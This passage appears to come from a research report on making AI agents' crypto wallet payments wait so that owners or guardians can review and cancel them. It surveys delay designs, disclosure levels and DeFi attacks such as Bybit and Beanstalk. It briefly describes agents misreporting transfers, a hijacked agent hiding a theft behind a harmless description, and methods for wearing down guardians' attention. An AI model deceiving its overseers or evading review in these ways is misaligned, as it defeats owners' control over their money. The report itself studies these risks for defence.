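4. At block 64, the contract checks the permission, finds that it is gone, and refuses the trade.

The owner has less than 13 minutes to act, because a revocation is sure to be final in time only if the owner sends it before block Δ − λ, which is block 44 here, or just under nine minutes after the trade. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that a revocation at block 50 might come too late, although in their proof they treat any revocation sent before the window closes as early enough. A late revocation isn't covered by the guarantee, but in practice it would often still work, because contracts on Ethereum read the latest block without waiting for it to become final.

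The example would also need a longer window on Ethereum itself. It uses Ethereum's 12-second blocks but assumes finality after four minutes. Ethereum normally takes about 15 minutes, or 75 blocks, to finalize, so a 64-block window would break the rule that Δ must exceed λ.

This calculation leaves out the time a person needs to notice a bad trade and decide what to do. In the example, an automatic alert about the agent's unusually slow responses has already prompted the owner to act. The threshold applies to each trade separately, so an agent could use up its whole $50,000 permission in five trades of $10,000 without any delay.

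The paper is theoretical. Ramil and colleagues name existing identity software that developers could use to build the framework, but they have not built it themselves. They recommend the challenge window to anyone who does.

### Buterin's advice

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, describes an email and messaging program that lets his AI write to him freely but asks him to confirm anything it sends to others. He has advised teams that connect AI to Ethereum wallets to require confirmation too, though he thinks it reasonable to let an agent spend up to $100 a day without it. He would also limit the number of transactions and the data in them, since an agent could leak private information by writing it into a public ledger.

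In the post, Buterin notes that malicious activity can finish before monitoring software detects it, and suggests supplementing monitoring with confirmation or time delays for critical actions. He also proposes requiring both a person and a language model to agree to a risky action, in the hope that they make different mistakes. The person could overrule the model only with "much more friction and/or time delay".

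In the second proposal, the delay restrains the human. If a scammer has persuaded an owner to make a payment and the model objects, the delay gives the owner time to reconsider. Buterin's post does not specify how long either delay should last or how to enforce it. His position in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Human-Verified AI Wallets for Crypto Transactions* is close to prior approval. He would have the AI suggest a plan and the user manually confirm large transfers, and he would not trust a language model with a transaction worth millions.

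### Checks without a fixed wait

Two Ethereum standards for agent wallets contain timing rules that are easy to mistake for delays. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) specifies a wallet that executes an agent's transaction only if it complies with a policy the owner has registered. The policy lists the permitted actions and contracts, the largest permitted payment and, optionally, a daily limit. The wallet must also check the agent's risk score and reject the action if the score is too high.

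A policy has a start time and an end time, and each action the agent signs has its own expiry time, but none of these delays an individual transaction. If an owner registers a policy on Monday with a start time on Tuesday, the agent can do nothing until Tuesday, and after that each permitted payment executes immediately. The standard has one function for carrying out a transaction, `executeAction`, and none for scheduling or cancelling one. The owner can revoke the whole policy, but this stops only later transactions.

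ERC-8196 includes a commitment to guard against the company that hosts the agent running the model repeatedly until it produces an output the company likes. The commitment doesn't give the owner advance notice of the payment. The standard also recommends "active containment" so that users can respond quickly to violations, but it doesn't define what that involves. Its status is final, which means that the text is settled, regardless of how many wallets follow it.

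The second standard, *ERC-8199* (Kim, 2026), is still a draft. It proposes a separate wallet for agents, into which the owner puts only as much money as the agent needs. The owner can withdraw the money at any time, and the agent has no access to the owner's main wallet. Kim calls the agent's access "time-gated", meaning that its key works only between two dates. The wallet can also call other contracts to check a transaction before and after it executes. A developer could add a real delay by writing a check that rejects any transaction nobody announced a day earlier, but the draft does not propose one.

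Beltrani's *Aegis Protocol V5*, a hackathon project, pauses an agent's trades while two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3, check the contract involved for traps such as hidden fees. The agent uses a Safe account, and all its transactions must pass through a module that blocks a trade if the models rate it too risky. The project ran on a test network. This inspection might save an agent from a fraudulent token, but it would have been little help to Lobstar Wilde, which sent genuine tokens to an ordinary address.

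Commercial wallet makers mostly ask for the owner's consent in advance. With Cobo, an agent submits a "pact" that limits what it may do, and gets no access until the owner has reviewed it. The pact can end automatically after a certain time, amount or number of transactions, and Cobo's server then disables the agent's key. MetaMask lets a user grant an application permission to spend, for example, 10 USDC a day on ether for a month, and advertises that the user no longer has to approve each purchase. Alchemy offers sessions with spending caps and expiry dates, and the owner can revoke a session instantly.

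Instant revocation is useful against an agent that makes many small mistakes, but it cannot reverse a single large transfer that has already gone through. With these products, the worst possible loss depends mostly on how carefully the owner set the limits.

### Holding or insuring the money

Other proposals deal with what happens to the money when an agent fails. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that no amount of training will make a language model completely reliable, so it proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which settles in advance who bears a loss. The researchers are from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, two universities and two companies that work on agent payments.

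Under the standard, the customer and the agent's provider sign an agreement, and the provider's fee goes into escrow until an evaluator decides whether to release it to the provider or refund the customer. Escrow is enough for a job like writing a report, but an agent that trades needs the customer's own money before anyone can judge the result, so an underwriter can insure that money for a premium. The underwriter may also require the provider to lock up collateral, which the provider forfeits if the agent fails in a way the policy covers.

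For their simulation, Hua and colleagues price the insurance like this:

premium = estimated chance of failure × (amount at risk − collateral) × (1 + markup)

Suppose a customer entrusts $10,000 to an agent, the underwriter puts the chance of losing it at 5%, the collateral is $4,000, and the markup is 20%. The premium is then 0.05 × $6,000 × 1.2 = $360. A customer who thought the chance of failure was 3% would expect to lose $300 and, unless very cautious, would decline the insurance. The job could then go ahead only if a human signed a statement accepting the full risk.

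The money is released when the required parties sign, with no fixed wait. If an AI assistant acts for the customer, the assistant must sign, and so must either the underwriter or the human. An insured job can therefore proceed without a person approving that release, although a person must have paid the premium. The agreement also sets deadlines for claims and disputes, but these concern money that has already moved.

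Hua and colleagues published the code and simulated 5,000 jobs, but they did not calibrate the simulation to real failure rates, so it cannot show what insuring a real agent would cost. Insurance has an advantage over a delay because it can pay out even when nobody notices the mistake in time. An underwriter might reasonably require a delay on large transfers as a condition of cover, though the standard has no such rule.

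*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) deals with purchases that a seller fulfils later and may have to refund. An operator collects the buyer's stablecoins after a hold, and must allow time for its own processing, block inclusion, finality and clock differences. If the operator disappears, the buyer can recover the money without its help. The hold was designed to protect the buyer when an order falls through, not to allow a veto of a purchase that the agent should never have made.

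The payment system AEP2 uses a smart contract to enforce a delay, but on the wallet's owner rather than the agent. FluxaPay's *Agent Debit Wallet* describes a wallet from which approved companies, called settlement processors, collect authorised payments. These payments settle later, in batches, so a dishonest payer could empty the wallet first. To prevent this, the contract makes withdrawals wait, for example for 24 hours, and extends the wait if a new payment order arrives. In FluxaPay's example, an order arrives after 12 hours and restarts the wait, which would then total 36 hours.

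This protects sellers, but it also prevents an owner whose agent has gone wrong from quickly withdrawing the money. An agent that keeps signing payment orders could keep extending the wait. Removing a processor might stop the payments faster, since owners choose which processors may collect from the wallet.

### Which designs impose a real delay?

Four of these fourteen designs (Warden, Slowlyy, WAIaaS and the challenge window) would make a payment wait for a fixed time during which someone could stop it. Only WAIaaS is available for agents that handle real money, and its developer doesn't say how many people use it. Slowlyy runs on a test network for human users, while Warden and the challenge window have not been built. No smart contract is known to enforce a working delay for agents in any of the four. An owner who wants that kind of delay would have to adapt a general timelock such as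 the Delay Modifier.

| Design | Wait before a payment | Who can stop it | What enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warden (Bardo) | 30 seconds to 24 hours | Monitoring program, optional guardians | Unfinished proxy | Deferred |
| Slowlyy | 30 minutes; 3 to 30 days planned | Owner | Unclear | Test network, for people |
| WAIaaS (Wallet Guy) | 15 minutes for $500 to $2,000 (example) | Owner | Program on the owner's computer | Available |
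| Challenge window (Ramil and colleagues) | 64 blocks above $10,000 (example) | Owner, by revoking the agent's permission | Wallet contract | Theory |
| Buterin's advice | Suggested for critical actions, no length given | Not specified | Not specified | Advice |
| ERC-8196 (Cronian and Johnson) | None | Owner, for later payments only | Wallet contract | Final standard |
| ERC-8199 (Kim) | None | Optional checking contracts | Wallet contract | Draft standard |
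| Aegis (Beltrani) | As long as the AI inspection takes | Two AI models | Wallet module | Test network |
| Cobo, MetaMask, Alchemy | None within the agreed limits | Owner, by setting limits or ending access | Company servers or smart accounts | Available |
| Agentic Risk Standard (Hua and colleagues) | Until the required parties sign | Customer or underwriter, by refusing to sign | Settlement software | Published code, simulation |
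| *Agentic Settlement Protocol* | A hold on the payment, with no veto window | Not designed for a veto | Payment protocol | Proposal |
| AEP2 wallet (FluxaPay) | No veto window; withdrawals wait, e.g. 24 hours | Not designed for a veto | Smart contract | Published documentation |

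## What is disclosed before execution, and who sees it?

During a delay, a guardian can cancel a bad transaction only if the disclosed information lets them recognise it as bad. Most timelocks publish each queued transaction in full, but in a form that few people understand. Software can translate the transaction into a sentence or run it on a copy of the blockchain to predict the result, but both methods can mislead. Public disclosure also lets other traders see what an agent is about to buy. Most of the evidence here comes from wallets and voting systems that people operate, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy.

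### One swap at three levels

Suppose an agent wants to swap 1,000 USDC for wrapped ether (WETH), a token version of ether, and will accept no less than 0.25 WETH. A guardian could see the swap in three forms:

| Level | What the guardian sees |
|---|---|
| Raw call data | `0x38ed1739…3b9aca00…03782dace9d90000…`, addressed to the exchange's contract |
| Decoded description | "Swap 1000 USDC for at least 0.25 WETH" |
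| Simulated effects | Wallet balance: −1,000 USDC, +0.253 WETH |

The contract receives the raw call data. The first eight characters after `0x` select the swap function, and `3b9aca00` is 1,000,000,000 in base 16, which means 1,000 USDC because USDC amounts are in millionths of a dollar. The data is exact, but hardly anyone can check it by eye, and approving it anyway is called "blind signing".

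The description in the table is an example from *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), a draft Ethereum standard for readable signing. In a file called a descriptor, a contract's developer states what each function does and how to display each number. The wallet checks that the file belongs to the contract, finds the function being called, and fills the transaction's values into a sentence. Wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched a public registry of these files in May 2026. According to *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), anyone can contribute a descriptor, independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet decides whom to trust. Automated systems can read the same files, so a guardian could be a program.

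Only a small fraction of the contracts in active use have a descriptor yet. The research firm Four Pillars counted 346 descriptors from 44 protocols on 7 May 2026. Delays also make the agent's swap harder to read, because it is nested inside the call that schedules it. A wallet that cannot decode the inner call may show only its hash. The guardian would then know that the agent had scheduled a call to the exchange, but not what the call would do.

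A simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state without sending it. The description gives the worst result the agent will accept, and the simulation gives the result it would get now. Bardo (2026), the planned agent system that includes the Warden delay, specifies a simulation tool that shows the agent each balance before and after, its change in dollars, and every stored value that would change. The system's event feed includes only whether the simulation succeeded, the computing cost, and how many balances changed, so a guardian who had only the feed could not tell whether a swap was good or would lose a lot of money.

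A guardian should not rely on the agent's own account of a transaction. Lobstar Wilde would probably have described its $450,000 transfer as a $300 gift. The decoded call would have shown the actual number of tokens, and a simulation with dollar values would have shown the loss.

### When the description does not match the call

A readable sentence can be false even if the wallet follows the standard. Castillo and colleagues describe a worthless token whose contract returns "USDT" as its name, so that sending it looks like sending real dollar tokens. A token name that contains the words "to vitalik.eth" can make a payment seem to go to Vitalik Buterin. A very long value can push the real recipient off the screen. Under the standard, wallets should therefore show full addresses next to names and warn about unknown tokens. Reviewers could catch a misleading descriptor, but Four Pillars notes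 that nobody yet pays them to vouch for descriptors.

In the takeover of Tornado Cash, the person who proposed the transaction described it falsely. Tornado Cash is a service that obscures the origin of crypto payments, and holders of its TORN tokens vote on changes to it. On 20 May 2023 they approved an upgrade that was supposedly the same as an earlier one, according to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance*. The code, which was public, contained an extra function. Unchained reported that the attacker used this function after the vote to replace the proposal's logic. The new version gave the attacker 1.2 million votes.

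*Be Careful What You Vote For* (DSHR's Blog, 2023) puts the number of legitimate votes at only about 700,000 and compares the voters to Californians who read a summary of a ballot measure but vote on the legal text. The attacker took 483,000 TORN and swapped most of them for 485 ETH, worth about $890,000 at the time. *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (The Block, 2023) reports that holders later approved a second proposal that returned control to them.

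An expert could have found the extra function during the vote, but a simulation then would have looked harmless because the attacker had not yet put the harmful code in place. The hash in an ordinary timelock would not have revealed the switch either, since it covers the address and the instruction but not the code at that address. Developers of many honest contracts also replace the code while keeping the same address. If an agent queues a deposit on Monday, the contract that receives it on Tuesday may run different code from what the guardian read. The guardian or the timelock should check for such a change just before execution.

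Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of the security firm CertiK, told Fortune (2023) that organisations like Tornado Cash should have outsiders audit their code, but that auditing every proposal is slow and expensive. An automated check would be cheaper. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 10,000 executed proposals on Ethereum and found 69 with clear malicious intent, nine of which the projects have confirmed. Another 475 were irresponsible because they deprived voters of information they needed.

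The detector first simulates a proposal through voting and execution. It then uses a language model to find, for each action, a passage in the description that justifies it. This works much better than asking the model whether the description and the code agree overall. In tests, the detector caught 98.3% of mismatches, and 81.7% of its alerts were correct. It also withstood about 80% of attacks from an adversary with partial knowledge of how it worked.

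People wrote these proposals, but the same check would suit an agent that has to give a reason for each transaction. Roughly one false alert in five is tolerable if an alert only prompts a person to look, but it would be a nuisance if every alert cancelled a transaction.

### What Bybit's signers approved

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, whose signers had approved a transaction they never saw on the page. Bybit kept the money in a Safe that needed at least three signatures. The attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe and planted malicious code in its web interface. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the deception:

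1. A signer opened what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets.
2. The malicious code replaced it with another transaction and sent that one to the signer's wallet for approval.
3. After the signature, the code put the original details back, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.

The substitute transaction was a delegate call to a function named `transfer` in the attackers' contract, with an amount of zero. Instead of transferring anything, the function used the full access that a delegate call gives to overwrite the stored address of the code that Bybit's wallet ran. This gave the attackers control of the wallet.

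All three levels of disclosure could have failed here. In the raw data, the field that marks a delegate call changed from 0 to 1, which was easy to miss. Bybit had also approved a legitimate delegate call a month earlier. A simple decoder would have reported a transfer of zero tokens. A simulation that listed only balance changes would have shown none, since the money left in later transactions. A full list of stored values would have shown the change, but only someone who knew what that value controlled would have understood it.

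Four Pillars argues that the signers could have stopped the theft if a separate signing device had shown them that the transaction would replace the wallet's code. That seems optimistic, because the attackers' contract was unlikely to have an accurate descriptor. The device would more likely have shown that the contract was unknown, which might still have been enough warning. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can make only ordinary transfers, and an internal service that checks signed transactions against fixed rules.

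A timelock would have queued the transaction that Bybit's signers actually signed, whatever their screens showed, so a guardian with independent software could have read the real transaction before it executed. A guardian who relied on the same compromised page might have seen the same false transfer. The lending protocol Radiant Capital had a similar problem, according to Four Pillars. Its developers checked a simulation, but malware sent a different transaction to their signing devices, and they signed over control of the protocol's contracts.

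### When a simulation goes out of date

A simulation can also be correct when it runs but wrong by the time the transaction executes. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a theft that exploited this gap to take 143.45 ETH, about $460,000, from one user. According to SC Media's *Transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets*, a fake website offered a small payment of ether, and the wallet's simulation showed a small gain. The attackers then changed a value in their contract, and the transaction the victim signed emptied the wallet.

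Such attacks exploit a general weakness of simulations, which cannot be fully accurate when the outcome depends on values that may change, such as the time or the transaction fee (Hu, He and Wang, 2025, *WalletProbe*). Results can also vary because a contract uses randomness or behaves differently in a simulation (Persson, 2024, *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*). Hu, He and Wang tested 39 browser wallets and security extensions and found that attackers could abuse every one of them to steal assets.

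In an ordinary wallet this gap lasts seconds, but a mandatory delay stretches it to hours or days. The earliest execution time is also public, and contracts can check the time, so an attacker could write one that works normally until the delay ends and then steals the deposit. A guardian can counter this by simulating the transaction with the clock set forward, and again shortly before execution. Bardo's specification has the agent simulate twice in its cautious "conservation" phase and stop if the results differ, but two runs a few seconds apart would not expose a change planned for the next day.

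Limits that a contract enforces at execution are more dependable than a forecast. For example, the swap has a minimum of 0.25 WETH, so if the exchange would pay less, the swap fails and the USDC stays in the wallet. A smart account could also reject any transaction that would leave its balance below a set amount or change the account's code.

### Owner, guardians or everyone

If an agent manages only its owner's money, the owner and a few guardians most need to see its plans. Notifying only the owner keeps the plans private, but nobody may be watching while the owner sleeps. Named guardians can cover those hours, but each could leak a planned trade or profit from it. A guardian program that reports only suspicious transactions to people may be safer.

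The case for public notice is stronger when an agent manages other people's deposits. Depositors usually cannot cancel a transaction, but they can withdraw before a change they dislike takes effect. Outsiders can also raise an alarm, although only someone with the right to cancel can stop the transaction. Depositors need notice mainly of changes to the rules, such as permission for the agent to invest in a new protocol, and much less of each trade within those rules. A vault could therefore publish rule changes in full and share the details of pending trades only with its guardians.

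### How a public notice invites front-running

Algithami advises agents to treat the mempool, where others can see pending transactions, as hostile. The usual attack is a sandwich, in which a trader buys just before someone else's purchase and sells just after it. A public timelock gives other traders hours of notice instead of seconds.

Many decentralised exchanges trade from a pool of two tokens and set the price by a simple rule: leaving fees aside, a trade must keep the product of the two amounts the same. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 4,000,000 USDC, a price of $4,000 per ETH. An agent announces that it will spend 40,000 USDC and accept at least 9.5 ETH. Left alone, it would receive 1,000 − (4,000,000,000 ÷ 4,040,000) = 9.90 ETH. An attacker sandwiches it instead:

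| Step | USDC in pool | ETH in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker spends 80,000 USDC | 4,080,000 | 980.39 | Attacker gets 19.61 ETH |
| Agent spends 40,000 USDC | 4,120,000 | 970.87 | Agent gets 9.52 ETH |
| Attacker sells 19.61 ETH | 4,038,439 | 990.48 | Attacker gets 81,561 USDC |

The attacker makes about $1,560, and the agent receives 0.38 ETH less, a loss of about $1,530. With a common trading fee of 0.3%, the attacker would pay nearly $500 and still profit.

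The minimum the agent will accept limits its loss. If it had set the minimum at 9.85 ETH, its swap would have failed after a purchase this large, and the attacker would have had to resell the ETH without a profit. But a delayed trade needs a lower minimum because the price can move during the wait, and a lower minimum lets an attacker take more.

Many timelocks also let anyone execute a transaction once the delay ends, which makes the attack even safer for the attacker. The attacker can put the first purchase, the agent's swap and the final sale into one transaction, so that either all three happen or none does. This removes the risk from price changes and lets the attacker borrow the 80,000 USDC just for that transaction. An owner can prevent this bundling by restricting who may execute. Simple payments, such as paying a data supplier, don't have this problem because they don't move a price.

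### When announcing a trade makes it cheaper

Announcing a trade can also help the trader. Dealers offer worse prices when they suspect the other side knows something they don't, and they cannot easily tell when a seller has no private information, such as a pension fund selling shares to pay pensions. *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1991) models a market in which a trader like this can announce the size of an order in advance. In the model, the announcement identifies the trade as one that carries no private information and gives others time to prepare to take the other side. The announcer's costs typically fall. The effect on other traders is ambiguous, partly because the orders that remain unannounced are more likely to come from people with private information.

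*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) concludes that when a trader is forced to sell, other large traders who know of the sale sell as well, then buy back after the price has dropped. Their selling pushes the price lower than the forced sale alone would have, so the distressed trader gets less money. This happens only if the other traders are large enough to move the price and there are too few other buyers to absorb the sales immediately.

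The two results apply to different trades. An agent that converts a fixed sum into ether every month resembles the pension fund. An agent that must sell tokens quickly to repay a loan resembles the distressed trader, especially if few people trade the token. An agent that has spotted a mispriced asset would lose either way, because its announcement would reveal the mispricing to everyone else.

A mandatory delay also removes part of the benefit that Admati and Pfleiderer describe. If every agent has to announce every trade, others can no longer infer from an announcement that the trader has no private information. They still get time to prepare, but someone may cancel the trade. A dishonest owner could announce a large sale to push the price down, buy, and then cancel the sale.

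Both papers model conventional markets without AI agents, where traders cannot place a purchase and a sale immediately before and after someone else's trade. On a public exchange pool, where they can, fully disclosing a large trade in advance will probably cost the agent more than it saves.

### Hiding the details during the wait

Several designs keep a transaction's details from other traders, and each also takes something away from outside watchers.

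With private submission, a user sends the transaction directly to a company that assembles blocks instead of to the mempool. This prevents most sandwich attacks if the company is honest. By itself, it does little to protect a trade under a public timelock, because the announcement has already revealed the trade. It can still hide exactly when the trade will execute if the owner has restricted who may execute it, and outside watchers lose only the last few seconds of warning.

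Commit-and-reveal hides the contents of the announcement. The agent queues a hash of the transaction combined with a secret random number, then reveals the transaction and the number at execution. The random number prevents outsiders from identifying the trade by hashing likely ones until one matches. The agent sends the details privately to the guardians, whose software recomputes the hash to check that they match. Everyone else can see that a transaction is waiting, but cannot tell whether it is a swap or a theft. If the guardians receive no details, or details that do not match, they should cancel the transaction. The agent also needs to submit the reveal privately, because otherwise the trade appears in the mempool just before it executes.

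An encrypted mempool hides a transaction until the network has fixed its place in the order, when it is too late to trade ahead of it. Somebody normally has to hold the decryption key. *Delay and Escrow in the blockchain* (2023) describes a simple scheme in which a trusted party publishes an encryption key and releases the matching decryption key at a set time. That party could release the decryption key early, share it with friends, or never release it. Splitting the key among a committee reduces this risk, though enough members could still collude. A time-lock puzzle needs no key holder, because opening it takes a long series of calculations that can't be divided among computers. A faster computer finishes sooner, so the opening time is only approximate.

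This kind of encryption suits the short period before a transaction enters a block. If it covered a whole 24-hour delay and the guardians had no key, they would have to decide whether to cancel the transaction without seeing its contents.

SecretDelay, a variant of the Delay Modifier, lets only chosen people see a transaction's details during the wait. Kolektivo developed it for communities that need to keep some transactions private, according to Gnosis Guild's *Introduction*. It queues only a hash. It encrypts the details so that only people with certain non-transferable tokens, called badges, can read them, as *About fork of Zodiac Modules* explains. The details become public after the transaction executes. The Safe's signers can also approve a transaction for immediate execution, for instance in an emergency. This adds little risk because the signers already control the wallet.

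This is probably the best of the four designs for an owner whose agent makes large trades, although Kolektivo did not build it for AI agents. The owner and guardians would hold badges, and the public would learn of each trade afterwards. Here too, the guardians' software should recompute the hash, or a hijacked agent could queue a theft but encrypt the details of a harmless payment. If the encryption service fails, the guardians cannot read the queue and should treat every item as suspect.

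| Design | Who can read the details during the delay | What outside watchers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Public timelock | Everyone | Nothing |
| Public timelock with private submission | Everyone | Sight of the final transaction in the mempool |
| Commit-and-reveal | People the agent tells | The details, until execution |
| Public timelock with encrypted mempool | Everyone | The content of the final transaction, until the network fixes its order |
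| SecretDelay | Holders of certain badges | The details, until after execution |

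## Does anyone notice a bad transaction in time?

A delay prevents a loss only if someone recognises the bad transaction and cancels it before the delay ends. In DeFi, defenders have stopped some thefts within hours and missed others that were publicly visible for a week. These cases involve protocols that people run, mostly organisations that vote on changes, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy.

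### Proposals that waited in public

The stablecoin project Beanstalk had a 24-hour delay and still lost about $77 million. Its token holders could pass an emergency proposal with two-thirds of the vote, provided a day had gone by since someone submitted it. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* reconstructs the attack of April 2022:

1. The attacker deposited some Beanstalk tokens, which gave them the right to make proposals, and submitted one that would transfer the protocol's assets to them.
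2. A day later, they took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A borrower receives and repays such a loan within a single transaction.
3. They deposited the borrowed money in Beanstalk and gained more than 78% of the votes.
4. They voted for the proposal, executed it immediately, and repaid the loan from the proceeds.

The Beanstalk proposal was presented as a donation to Ukraine, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024). The theft took place at about 12:24 UTC on 17 April. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) says the team then shut off voting and paused the protocol. The team could presumably have done this a day earlier if anyone had understood the proposal.

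The delay also came too early. The proposal presumably had little support during those 24 hours, so it was easy to ignore, and there was no further wait after the deciding vote. An agent's guardian could similarly dismiss a scheduled $40,000 transfer as impossible because the wallet holds only $500, and then a deposit could arrive before the transfer executes.

Yam Finance stopped an attack in less than four hours. At 09:08 UTC on 9 July 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to take over its $3.1 million treasury, and a minute later cast enough votes to reach the quorum. The attacker acted through a contract, so the proposal did not appear among the ordinary transactions on Etherscan, a site for browsing Ethereum's records. Outside security researchers noticed it anyway and alerted Yam's guardians, according to *July 9th 2022 Governance Attack Postmortem* (rossgalloway, 2022). The guardians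 judged the proposal malicious because it contained unpublished code. Yam's rules allow people to cancel a proposal if its author no longer holds enough votes. The attacker had already sold the voting tokens, so the proposal was cancelled at 12:41. The guardians also had a shared wallet for emergencies, but they did not need it because the attacker had made the mistake of selling the tokens.

Outsiders have raised the alarm in other cases too. Binance said its monitoring found a malicious DAO proposal with less than 48 hours to go and helped to stop it (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*). About $1.2 million was at stake. In June 2026, researchers at L2BEAT flagged a proposal to Tornado Cash, again because it pointed to unpublished code. Another researcher found that the proposal would replace the organisation's address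 with one that began with the same 15 characters, according to Protos' *Tornado Cash DAO faces ‘malicious’ governance attack, researchers warn*.

These protocols hold other people's money and have a public following. An individual's agent has neither, so volunteers are unlikely to check its queued transactions.

Attackers can also wait for defenders to lose interest. Feichtinger and colleagues describe two examples. At Build Finance in February 2022, members spotted a takeover proposal on the project's Discord channel and voted it down. The attacker moved the tokens to another wallet and tried again the next day. Nobody noticed the second proposal, which passed and cost about $470,000. At Synthetify, whose DAO had been inactive for months, an attacker submitted more than 20 spam proposals over two months, each with a seven-day vote. Nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then submitted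 a proposal that contained the theft, and it passed unopposed.

An attacker with some influence over an AI agent could use the same method, making the agent announce odd but harmless transactions until its guardian stopped checking the announcements.

### When noticing is not enough

Someone who notices a bad proposal also needs a way to stop it. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines ten attacks in which someone acquired voting tokens to pass a harmful proposal. Five failed, and in all five a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Someone at Yuan Finance also had a veto but did not use it, and the attack there succeeded. Ten cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and these powers may not be the reason all five attacks failed. Of the 48 large DAOs in the study, 15 had nobody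 who could stop a malicious proposal after it had passed.

Compound, a lending protocol, had no one with a veto in July 2024. Its voters defeated two malicious proposals from the same attackers, but cast fewer votes against the second. Pahari and colleagues think the voters expected the third to fail too. Supporters cast 82% of their votes in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal narrowly passed. Compound has since appointed someone with a veto.

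People who cannot cancel a transaction may still have time to protect themselves from it. In November 2026 someone promised new AI tools in a proposal at Unlock Protocol, a membership platform, but the voting page listed three calls that would transfer ownership to the submitter. According to Coin Insider's *Unlock Warns Base Users to Revoke Approvals Over Proposal*, the proposal was submitted on 19 November and passed on 29 November with 60.8% of the votes, and the timelock delayed it until 1 December. Unlock's developers could not override the vote, but they told users on the Base network to withdraw, by 30 November, the permissions that let Unlock's contracts take payments from their wallets. The timelock gave careful users a day or two to do this, but it did not protect the treasury.

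A delay can also slow the repair of an error. In 2026, contributors to the lending protocol Moonwell noticed a faulty price within four minutes and immediately cut the limits on the affected token. But correcting the price required a five-day vote and timelock, according to The Defiant's *Moonwell Loses $8.7 Million to Mamo Price Manipulation on Base*. The error left Moonwell with $1.78 million in bad debt.

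### How quickly defenders react

The largest early study of DeFi attacks, *SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), suggests that defenders often had some warning but were slow to act. It covers 181 incidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain between April 2018 and April 2022. In 103 of them (56%), the attacker put a contract on the blockchain before using it to steal anything. The time in between, which Zhou and colleagues call the "rescue time frame", averaged about an hour for attacks on flaws in a protocol's design. A few long gaps raised that average, so most were probably much shorter.

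This gap is much less useful than a delay window because the attacker does not announce a target. Defenders would have had to pick out the attacker's contract from all the other new ones, work out from its machine code what it would do, and find a way to block it. Zhou and colleagues knew of no tool that did this in time.

They also found that of the 87 victims that could pause their protocol, one did so within an hour of the attack beginning, 25 within six hours, 43 within a day and 51 within two days.

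Responses in more recent cases look faster. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) covers 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and verifies the timing of 52 interventions. Small groups of key holders typically contained an incident in about 30 minutes, and appointed councils in 60 to 90 minutes. Votes by token holders took days or weeks.

The two studies are hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues counted from the start of the incident and included protocols that never paused. Elem and Talmon counted from the first credible alert and timed only cases in which someone intervened, so their figures leave out the time before anyone noticed and the attacks that nobody tried to stop. Councils acted more slowly than key holders but had a higher average containment rate, 54% against 38%. However, there were only nine council cases, and they may have involved easier problems.

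In all these cases the defenders were trying to stop a theft already under way. The theft at Radiant Capital in October 2024 began at 15:46 UTC, and the project's council had paused the affected markets by 17:40, but about $50 million was gone. A two-hour response would have been fast enough if the same transactions had been waiting in a 24-hour timelock, but someone would have had to notice the announcement, which is much harder than noticing missing money.

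### A simple model of detection

The value of a delay for a single transaction can be written as:

expected loss avoided = chance that the transaction is bad × loss if it executes × share of bad transactions caught in time

Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's $40,000 transfers is bad. Without a delay, the expected loss is $40 per transfer. If a delay allows half of the bad transfers to be stopped, it saves an average of $20 per transfer, before subtracting any losses caused by waiting.

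The share caught depends on how fast people notice. The simplest assumption is a constant rate of detection, so that if half of all bad transactions come to light in the first hour, half of the rest do so in the second, and so on. With a median detection time *m*, a window of length *w* then catches:

share caught = 1 − 2^(−w/m)

With a median of one hour, a 10-minute window catches 1 − 2^(−1/6), or about 11%, and a 24-hour window catches nearly all. The guardian also needs time to respond. If it takes 30 minutes to confirm the problem and cancel, only bad transactions noticed at least 30 minutes before the end of the window count. The last column of the table shows how many of the 87 victims in Zhou and colleagues' study had paused by then:

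| Window | Caught, if half are noticed within an hour | Caught, with 30 minutes to respond | Victims that had paused, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11% | 0% | At most 1% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 29% | 1% |
| 6 hours | 98% | 98% | 29% |
| 24 hours | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 49% |
| 48 hours | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 59% |

The model's one-hour median looks far too short for the defenders of that period, who took more than a day. The last column probably understates what a good guardian could do now, because monitoring has improved and some victims may have seen no point in pausing after the money had gone. It is still a reason not to assume that a 24-hour window is long enough to catch every bad transaction.

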